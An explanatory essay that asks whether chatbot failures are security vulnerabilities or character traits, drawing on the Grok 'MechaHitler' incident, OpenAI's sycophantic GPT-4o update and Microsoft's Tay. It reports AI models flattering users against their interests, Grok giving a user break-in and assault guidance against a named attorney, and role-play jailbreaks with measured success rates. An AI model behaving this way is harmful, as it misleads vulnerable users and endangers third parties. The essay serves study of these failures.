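# When a Model Failure Is an Attack Surface and When It Is a Character Trait

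## What counts as a vulnerability and what counts as a disposition

Chatbots and agents (models that can act through software tools) built on large language models have recurring faults. They tell people what they want to hear, stop behaving in the manner users expect, and carry out instructions they should refuse. Engineers describe these faults with terms from two fields. In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make models behave as people intend, a disposition or character trait is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations without anyone trying to bring it out.

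Whether a company calls a failure a vulnerability or a disposition affects how it measures and fixes the failure. A company that calls it a vulnerability will usually count successful attacks and look for something to patch. If the company calls it a disposition, it is more likely to measure how often ordinary users encounter it and to change how it trains the next model.

### The behaviours and the terms

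Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. For example, a user tells their side of a quarrel, and a model declares that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. This example comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) limits it to cases where a model changes a factual answer when the user voices an opinion.

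A model's persona is the character it presents in conversation, by default a helpful assistant. Persona drift is movement away from that default during a conversation. For example, a model might begin by giving a lonely user practical advice and end up speaking as a soulmate who wants the user to see less of their friends.

Overcompliance means following a request or instruction that the model should have refused, questioned or ignored. An office assistant overcomplies if it pays an invoice because of an instruction in an incoming email.

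Jailbreaks and prompt injections are methods of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives hidden text on a web page as the typical case. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. Both methods work by producing overcompliance, which also happens without an attacker, for instance when a tired employee asks an agent to delete the wrong folder and it does so without question.

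An attack surface is the set of all points at which an adversary can influence a system. For a conventional program, these include login forms and network connections. For a language model, they also include the text it reads, so each web page an agent opens adds slightly to its attack surface. A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, what they can do and what needs protecting. For an email agent, the adversaries might be strangers who can send it messages but cannot log in, and the contents of the mailbox might be what needs protecting. In a threat model for sycophancy, it is hard to specify who causes the harm.

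Talk of a model's character presupposes a default persona, which comes from training. In pre-training, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, articles, code and web conversations. Predicting what a character in a novel will say next takes some model of that character, so the network learns to write in many voices. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that such a network already works as a crude chatbot, because if the input is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the network will write the Assistant's next line. In post-training, developers shape this Assistant by adjusting the network's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The usual methods are example conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against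 a written specification (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*). The persona picks up whatever these methods reward, including traits nobody asked for. Human ratings can encourage a model to put agreement or flattery above accuracy, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*, and most such ratings capture what people like in the short term. Lu and colleagues conclude from experiments on three models that post-training moves a model towards the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there, so it can drift.

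### Three ways to draw the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

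In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may garble a few characters. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes it again from what he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, an adversary who can change the message on its way, because she can compute a new checksum for her altered version so that the two numbers match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, a short number computed from both the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob share. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a number that Bob will accept. Bob receives a corrupted message in both cases, but which defence works depends on whether someone corrupted it intentionally.

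Most cases involving language models are less clear than the analogy, because a confused user and an attacker can type the same sentence and get the same reply, whereas noise does not look like Eve. Lin and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. They say a security problem needs an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability for the adversary to use. They also describe models that are overly trusting because of an alignment problem, which they class as a safety weakness, and note that these models are easier to manipulate by prompt injection. The same safety weakness therefore becomes a vulnerability when an attacker wants the contents of the mailbox. Intent is a fairly good way to classify incidents, but it is much less useful for classifying the weakness behind an incident, since a weakness has no intent.

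The security profession's definition of a vulnerability adds a condition about the kind of harm. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and their identifying numbers. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that secrets leak, an unauthorised person alters data or behaviour, or the system stops working for the people who need it. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

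The rules forbid deciding a case solely on the basis that the product is an AI system, so model failures are eligible in principle. But they may still not qualify. A model that praises a hopeless business plan, for example, doesn't leak secrets, alter records or interrupt the service. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes false statements by OpenAI's models, and even jailbreaks.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, and requires neither an adversary nor a security impact. The paper adopts this term because many serious reports about machine-learning systems, especially reports of bias, do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability and therefore have no established route to the developer.

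Defining a flaw by a model's stated intent and scope has a weakness, because the developer writes both. A company that lists "may agree too readily with users" among its model's known limitations may have put sycophancy out of bounds for flaw reports. Cattell and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They want developers to publish extended model cards, which set out what a model is for. They also want a procedure for widening the stated scope when people commonly use a model in ways its developer did not plan, and an independent panel to settle disputes. With those in place, "flaw" is a workable category that covers sycophancy, drift and overcompliance, but it does not separate a vulnerability from a disposition, because both are flaws.

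### Five questions for sorting a failure

People who have to classify a particular failure tend to ask some of the following.

- Does it need an adversary?
- Does it occur in ordinary use?
- Is it stable across situations?
- Is the person harmed the one typing, or someone else?
- Is there a discrete repair?

No organisation has adopted the five questions as a set, and organisations have their own shorter tests. NVIDIA decides whether a model's behaviour deserves a CVE number by asking whether the model failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is unique to that model. The five questions overlap, but they can give different answers about the same behaviour, as they do for sycophancy.

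Sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, without an adversary. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations. On this evidence sycophancy is a disposition, and Anthropic calls it "a common trait in AI assistants".

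Stability is less clear. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% where the user pushed back against Claude's view and 9% where the user did not. One can read these numbers as a trait that is present throughout and stronger in some settings, much as a shy person is shyer at parties. One can also read the last pair as a crude technique: if the model will not agree with you, object. Cattell and colleagues have a useful comparison here. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, and a report of one missed message helps nobody very much. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting mail past the filter. Pushing back on Claude is easy, but as a procedure it is feeble, since more than four fifths of the conversations with pushback contained no sycophancy. (The comparison is also observational. Users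 who push back may differ from other users in ways that matter.)

These failures also differ in who is harmed. In a jailbreak the user gets what they want and the harm falls on others, while in a prompt injection the user is the target. A sycophantic reply mostly harms the user, who enjoys it at the time. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who waits for complaints will hear few. Often a third person is involved too. When Claude hears only one side and agrees that an absent partner is in the wrong, some of the harm falls on the partner, who never sees the conversation.

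Conventional vulnerabilities usually have an identifiable repair. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the United States government's vulnerability database, gives a version of the CVE definition in which mitigation "typically involves coding changes". Under the CVE Program's current rules, whether two problems count as one vulnerability or two depends on whether they can be fixed independently. Cattell and colleagues doubt that repair works this way in machine learning, where a remedy may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose, and where a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states to compare.

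Anthropic's remedy for sycophancy doesn't fit neatly with treating it as either a vulnerability or a disposition. The company identified the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial relationship scenarios around them. In training, Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of the model graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The company then tested the result by starting new models partway through real conversations in which older versions had already flattered the user. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The training was as narrowly targeted as a patch, but sycophancy also fell in the other areas of guidance, as one would expect if the training had shifted a general tendency.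 Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop, because much else changed between the two models.

On balance, sycophancy in everyday guidance looks like a disposition. But suppose a user wants a written opinion that a business partner acted dishonestly, in order to show it to others, and keeps objecting until the model supplies one. The model is the same, and the failure still resembles a disposition in that it occurs in ordinary use and the repair is retraining. But it now also has two features of a vulnerability, an adversary and a victim other than the user.

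### One probability, two measures

The standard measure of a disposition is the base rate, the share of ordinary conversations in which a failure occurs. For a vulnerability, it is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Developers tend to report these results separately. In its June 2026 account of the model Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic lists its tests of vulnerability to malicious attack separately from its alignment assessment.

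A failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per conversation will occur about 1,000 times in a million ordinary conversations. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent tries, each with the same chance, the probability that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the probability of at least one success in N independent tries, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

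The number is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of the conversations they studied, about 1 in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At 100 million conversations a day that would be 76,000 daily. (They measured potential, and could seldom observe what users went on to believe or do.)

The same probability supports both descriptions because the formula has no term for who makes the tries, or why. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) relies on this. It defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour, and uses it to forecast both misuse, such as extracting instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and power-seeking actions by the model. The formula above assumes that every query has the same probability. When the probabilities differ, the chance of at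 least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. The same calculation applies to the developer's own testing. A failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each conversation has a 37% chance of never appearing in a trial of 1,000 conversations.

A developer worried about a disposition cares about the total number of failures, since each one reaches a different person, but an attacker needs only one success and can ignore the refusals. The same improvement to the model therefore matters differently to each.

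| Chance of failure per conversation | Failures in a million ordinary conversations | Attacker's chance of success in 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | about 690 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 39% | about 1,390 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% | about 6,930 |

Cutting the probability of a failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 spares 900 people in every million conversations, but an attacker with an automated script can make up for it by running the script ten times as long. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder reported that attackers in a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. The rate would presumably be lower after one attempt and higher after a hundred.

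The 63% figure holds only if every try has the same chance of producing a failure, and real requests differ a great deal. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred touches a subject on which the model fails 10% of the time, and that it never fails on anything else. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. An attacker who knows the subject succeeds within ten tries about 65% of the time, but one who needs an answer on any other subject never succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this variation into its estimates and shows that an attack method that looks weaker on a single try can overtake a stronger one when both get more tries. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to bring the behaviour out.

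Ordinary users come across those queries by accident, while attackers search for them, keep what works and can pass it on. Attackers therefore usually do far better than random tries would suggest. When Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When they first instructed the models to play a character likely to comply, between 65% and 89% were harmful. Even at 65%, one prepared attempt does slightly better than the thousand random ones in the worked example.

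## The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler for much of the day. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. Over the next four days Musk, xAI and critics gave differing explanations, which variously blamed users, the instructions xAI had given the model, and the model itself.

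### The instructions and the posts

Users of X can put a question to Grok by tagging it in a post, and Grok replies in public. The reply depends on the question, on earlier posts in the thread and on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company supplies with every conversation. xAI began publishing this prompt in May 2025, after Grok had answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for those replies, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

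Outsiders could therefore see when the prompt changed in July. Most of the dates below come from Saeedy's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The entry for 7 July comes from xAI's later account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
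| --- | --- |
| 16 May | xAI publishes a prompt telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media |
| 6 July | A rewritten prompt tells Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7 July, 11 pm Pacific time | An update to other code brings back a set of old instructions |
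| 8 July, at night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 11 July | A new instruction tells Grok not to trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media blindly |
| 15 July | xAI restores a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" claims |

The rewrite of 6 July followed a complaint from Musk. In June Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk called this a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

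The best-known thread of 8 July began with a screenshot of a woman reacting to a sexist comment about women in the military. A user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic catchphrase (Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reproduces the exchange). Grok apparently also misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what seems to be the same video to 2021 and found no sign that she was connected to the account Grok tagged.

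Far-right figures soon noticed. Under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, someone asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Other users asked how to break into the house of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assault him. Grok suggested tools and used his posting habits to estimate when he would be asleep.

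### Manipulation by users

"Grok was too compliant to user prompts," Musk wrote on 9 July, in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." His explanation describes both a trait, eagerness to please, and an attack, manipulation by an adversary. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants on rogue X* (2025) presented it as an attempt to blame users. The day before, the web version of Grok had generated a similar explanation, that a troll had exploited "a prompt injection vulnerability". This is poor evidence because the chatbot had first denied that the post in question existed.

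Users did provoke some of the worst material. The Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* reports that the violent posts about Stancil came in response to prompts from hundreds of people. But "manipulated" suggests that users had to overcome some resistance, and in the exchanges Saeedy describes they met none. When a user asked for instructions for a break-in, Grok gave them. This was overcompliance rather than a jailbreak, and malicious people could exploit it simply by asking.

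Grok's antisemitic remark about the surname is harder to blame on users. In that thread, Grok was answering a neutral question, "Who is this lady?", and the far-right accounts arrived and began provoking it only afterward.

Some of the other posts that reporters called unprompted are weaker evidence. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* notes that Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code, without anyone asking for it. But Grok had already posted "Heil Hitler" in that thread, and a user had asked for a joke about the Holocaust, which made such a reference more likely.

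### The upstream update

xAI published a fuller explanation in the night of 11 to 12 July, along with an apology. It blamed a change to code that runs "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares what the model reads before it writes a reply. This was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included.

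To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three lines in the old instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

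This is a better explanation than Musk's because it gives a reason why Grok was so compliant on that day. The timing also fits, since sixteen hours after 11 pm is 3 pm Pacific time on 8 July, and Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon. A bot told to match the tone of a thread could also be expected to add an 88 to a conversation full of Nazi jokes.

The surname remark fits less well, since nothing antisemitic appears in the reported part of that thread before Grok's reply. There is a possible route. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had posted about the floods, and Grok can draw on live posts from X. If it picked up what other people were writing about that account, it may have been echoing users who were not talking to it at all. (This is a guess, but it would match xAI's description of a bot susceptible to existing posts.)

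Two other facts count against xAI's explanation. Axios found that on 5 July, two days before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and linked this to "anti-traditional" content. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. Old code could well contain lines that were never published, but in that case the published prompt was not the whole of Grok's instructions, and outsiders could not check xAI's account of the rest.

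The weakest part of xAI's explanation is its claim that the failure was independent of the model. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. One might expect an instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread to produce rude replies, so the antisemitism must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. To show that the model made no difference, xAI would have needed to give the same lines to other models and find that they praised Hitler too. The experiments it described tested only the wording, so at most they show that this model needed those lines to behave as it did on 8 July. A model that abandons its values when told to be engaging has a disposition to do so, even if it takes a particular instruction to bring that out.

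### The published prompt and the training

Many critics blamed the prompt of 6 July instead. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote that the new prompts had turned Grok into "an antisemitism machine", although he also said that its use of "every damn time" was not new. The prompt was changing Grok's answers. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users had noticed a shift in Grok's politics. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions.

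The New York Times later tested this. According to The Decoder, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked which side of politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

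This is good evidence that a few sentences can change Grok's politics without retraining. But the questions concerned ordinary politics, so it is not evidence that the "politically incorrect" line caused the posts about Hitler. xAI does not seem to have thought the line caused them, since it restored the permission a week after removing it. Restoring it was not a clean test of its effect, because Grok 4 had replaced the earlier model on 9 July.

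Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the posts, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. Axios pointed out that Musk had trained Grok on posts from X, where he had loosened the rules on extremist speech. Both accounts plausibly explain where the material came from, but neither shows that Grok was more likely than other models to use it.

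On 15 July xAI disclosed that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when users asked for its surname, found the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by adding lines to the prompt, including one telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). xAI had already removed the old code, and Grok 4 was a different model, but it still took its name and views from whatever text it found. That looks more like a trait than the effect of a leftover line of code, although the decision to let the model search also contributed.

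xAI was probably right about what set off the events of 8 July. The instructions brought out a readiness to take cues from surrounding text, and hostile users then made the results much worse. But xAI did not show that this readiness had nothing to do with the model.

### Fixes and blame

Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, asked in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. The answer affects both how to fix the problem and whom to blame. If users manipulated a system that was working properly, xAI should block them and filter their requests, and most of the blame is theirs. If a bad update was the cause, xAI should delete the faulty lines and ask who approved them. If the prompt of 6 July was at fault, responsibility lies with whoever wanted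 a politically incorrect chatbot, and Musk had publicly asked for one. If the model itself was at fault, xAI would have to retrain it, which is slower and more expensive, and the blame would fall on the people who chose the data and the rewards.

xAI mostly chose the quick repairs. It deleted posts, suspended Grok's replies and said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A filter of that kind can work whatever the cause, since it checks what comes out. xAI also removed the old code, published the new prompt and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", a phrase that still hints at misbehaving users. On 8 July it had spoken of updating the model "where training could be improved". Four days later it said the model was not involved, whereas OpenAI had traced its own chatbot's flattery that spring to training. Grok 4 was not a response to the incident,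 as xAI had planned the release beforehand.

xAI published neither a base rate nor an attack success rate. The nearest thing to a measurement is in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), in which sixteen members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Without the total number of replies in that hour, nobody can turn this into a rate. The letter blamed xAI's review process before deployment. It asked what tests had preceded the updates of May and July, and whether xAI planned any version in which antisemitic remarks would be "a feature rather than a bug". The complaint about testing holds even if Musk was right about manipulation, because a company that puts a chatbot on X can expect trolls to talk to it.

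### Tay and the image edits of 2026

A well-known precedent was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016, and within a day it was praising Hitler on Twitter. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) quotes Microsoft's Peter Lee, who wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." That description fits Tay better than it fits Grok. Users could type "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed (CNNMoney, 2016), and a developer can remove a function like that. However, Tay also produced some offensive replies without being told what to say.

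The question of blame came up again at the end of 2025, when users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. According to The Star (2026), X threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, and Musk said that Grok made images only at users' request and that "hacking" sometimes produced unexpected results.

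Regulators have directed their cases at the companies. The California Attorney General comes closest to alleging faulty design, saying in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) that xAI built and marketed a "spicy mode", which "unsurprisingly" led to such images. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers similar questions about X's duties as a platform under British law. Ofcom had made no finding against X by its October update. The European case was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk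 reports had assessed Grok.

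## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, less than three months before the Grok incident, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people and flattered them far more than the old one had, even though nobody had attacked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On 2 May it published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that traced the failure to the company's own training and testing.

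Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. ChatGPT praised a business plan for selling excrement on a stick. When someone wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour of conversation it insisted they were a divine messenger. People post the replies that shock them most, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way, and OpenAI gave no rate in its postmortem. OpenAI did say that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

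### The extra reward signal

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new post-training. The last stage of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write replies that score highly. The score combines several reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's behavior depends on the choice of signals and their weights.

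The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not identify the primary signal or give any weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can write a frank reply or a flattering one.

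| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training shifts from favouring the frank reply to favouring the flattering one when the primary signal's weight falls below 62.5%. This happens even though the primary signal still scores the frank reply higher by the same margin, and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

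User approval is a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI said in its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and in OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had first gone out with a system message that had unintended effects. Instructions may therefore have contributed to the sycophancy, as they did to the problem with Grok.

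### What OpenAI tested before the launch

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version of GPT-4o went through before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
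| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentioned no problem |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users, who got either the old version or the new one | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was the least likely of the four to find this fault, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test, and might do better the more it flattered. The good result was evidence that people liked the update, but very weak evidence that the update was good for them.

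The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. They noticed that something was wrong, although they were not looking for sycophancy and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

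OpenAI admitted in its postmortem that the safety evaluations a model had to pass before release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". In this threat model, a user causes harm by getting dangerous help from the model, and the people who need protection are mostly people other than the user. Tests built on it consist of requests that a bad actor might make, and the model passes by refusing them. GPT-4o could have passed every such test and still congratulated someone on giving up their medication, because that person had asked for nothing forbidden and meant no harm.

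OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health, where the user need not be malicious. It had evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this work a condition of release.

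The threat model explains why no safety test blocked the update, but not why the offline evaluations missed the problem, since they covered personality and had nothing to do with malicious users. OpenAI said those evaluations were not broad or deep enough. A company that had included sycophancy in its threat model would still have had to write a good test for it, which is harder than testing for refusals. Most graders will agree that a model failed if it gives instructions for making poison, but they will agree less often on how much encouragement is too much for a nervous person with a mediocre plan.

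Georgetown Law offers a different explanation, that OpenAI was cutting back on safety. The company had dissolved one of its safety teams in 2024, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have made it easier to overrule the testers. But several more weeks of the same tests would probably not have stopped the update, since none of them measured sycophancy and the A/B test results would have stayed favorable.

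### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly eased much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

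Both steps resemble the response to a faulty software release more than the slow retraining one might expect for a character trait. A rollback is a single repair that works even if nobody knows which change caused the problem, but it discards the good parts of an update along with the bad. This rollback also returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of sycophancy, which OpenAI had not been measuring before launches.

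OpenAI's longer-term promises mostly concerned its review process. The most important was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even where it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions to go on and even if the A/B tests looked good. That is an exact description of the choice it had got wrong in April. OpenAI also promised to

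- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users try new versions before release, if they opted in;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

Under these promises, a failure in ordinary use could stop a release just as a successful attack could. OpenAI would still decide how much sycophancy is too much, and it did not publish a threshold.

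Two of the remedies in the first account are less convincing. One was to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after each reply, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. The other was to let users choose among several default personalities. That would help people who dislike flattery, but they are not the people most at risk from it.

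Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises. In a brief at the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged an independent check. The brief also quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who thought a full remedy would need substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

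Some of OpenAI's later testing moved away from the malicious user. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health to test how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress, who need not be trying to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI had also introduced parental controls in September 2025 and was preparing a feature that would let adult users name someone for it to notify if the user seemed to need support. These measures protect the user and show how far OpenAI's attention had shifted since the postmortem, in which it said that advice on deeply personal matters had not been a primary focus.

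### *Raine v. OpenAI*

By 2026 OpenAI was also defending its earlier choices in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed to his death, and the case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o.

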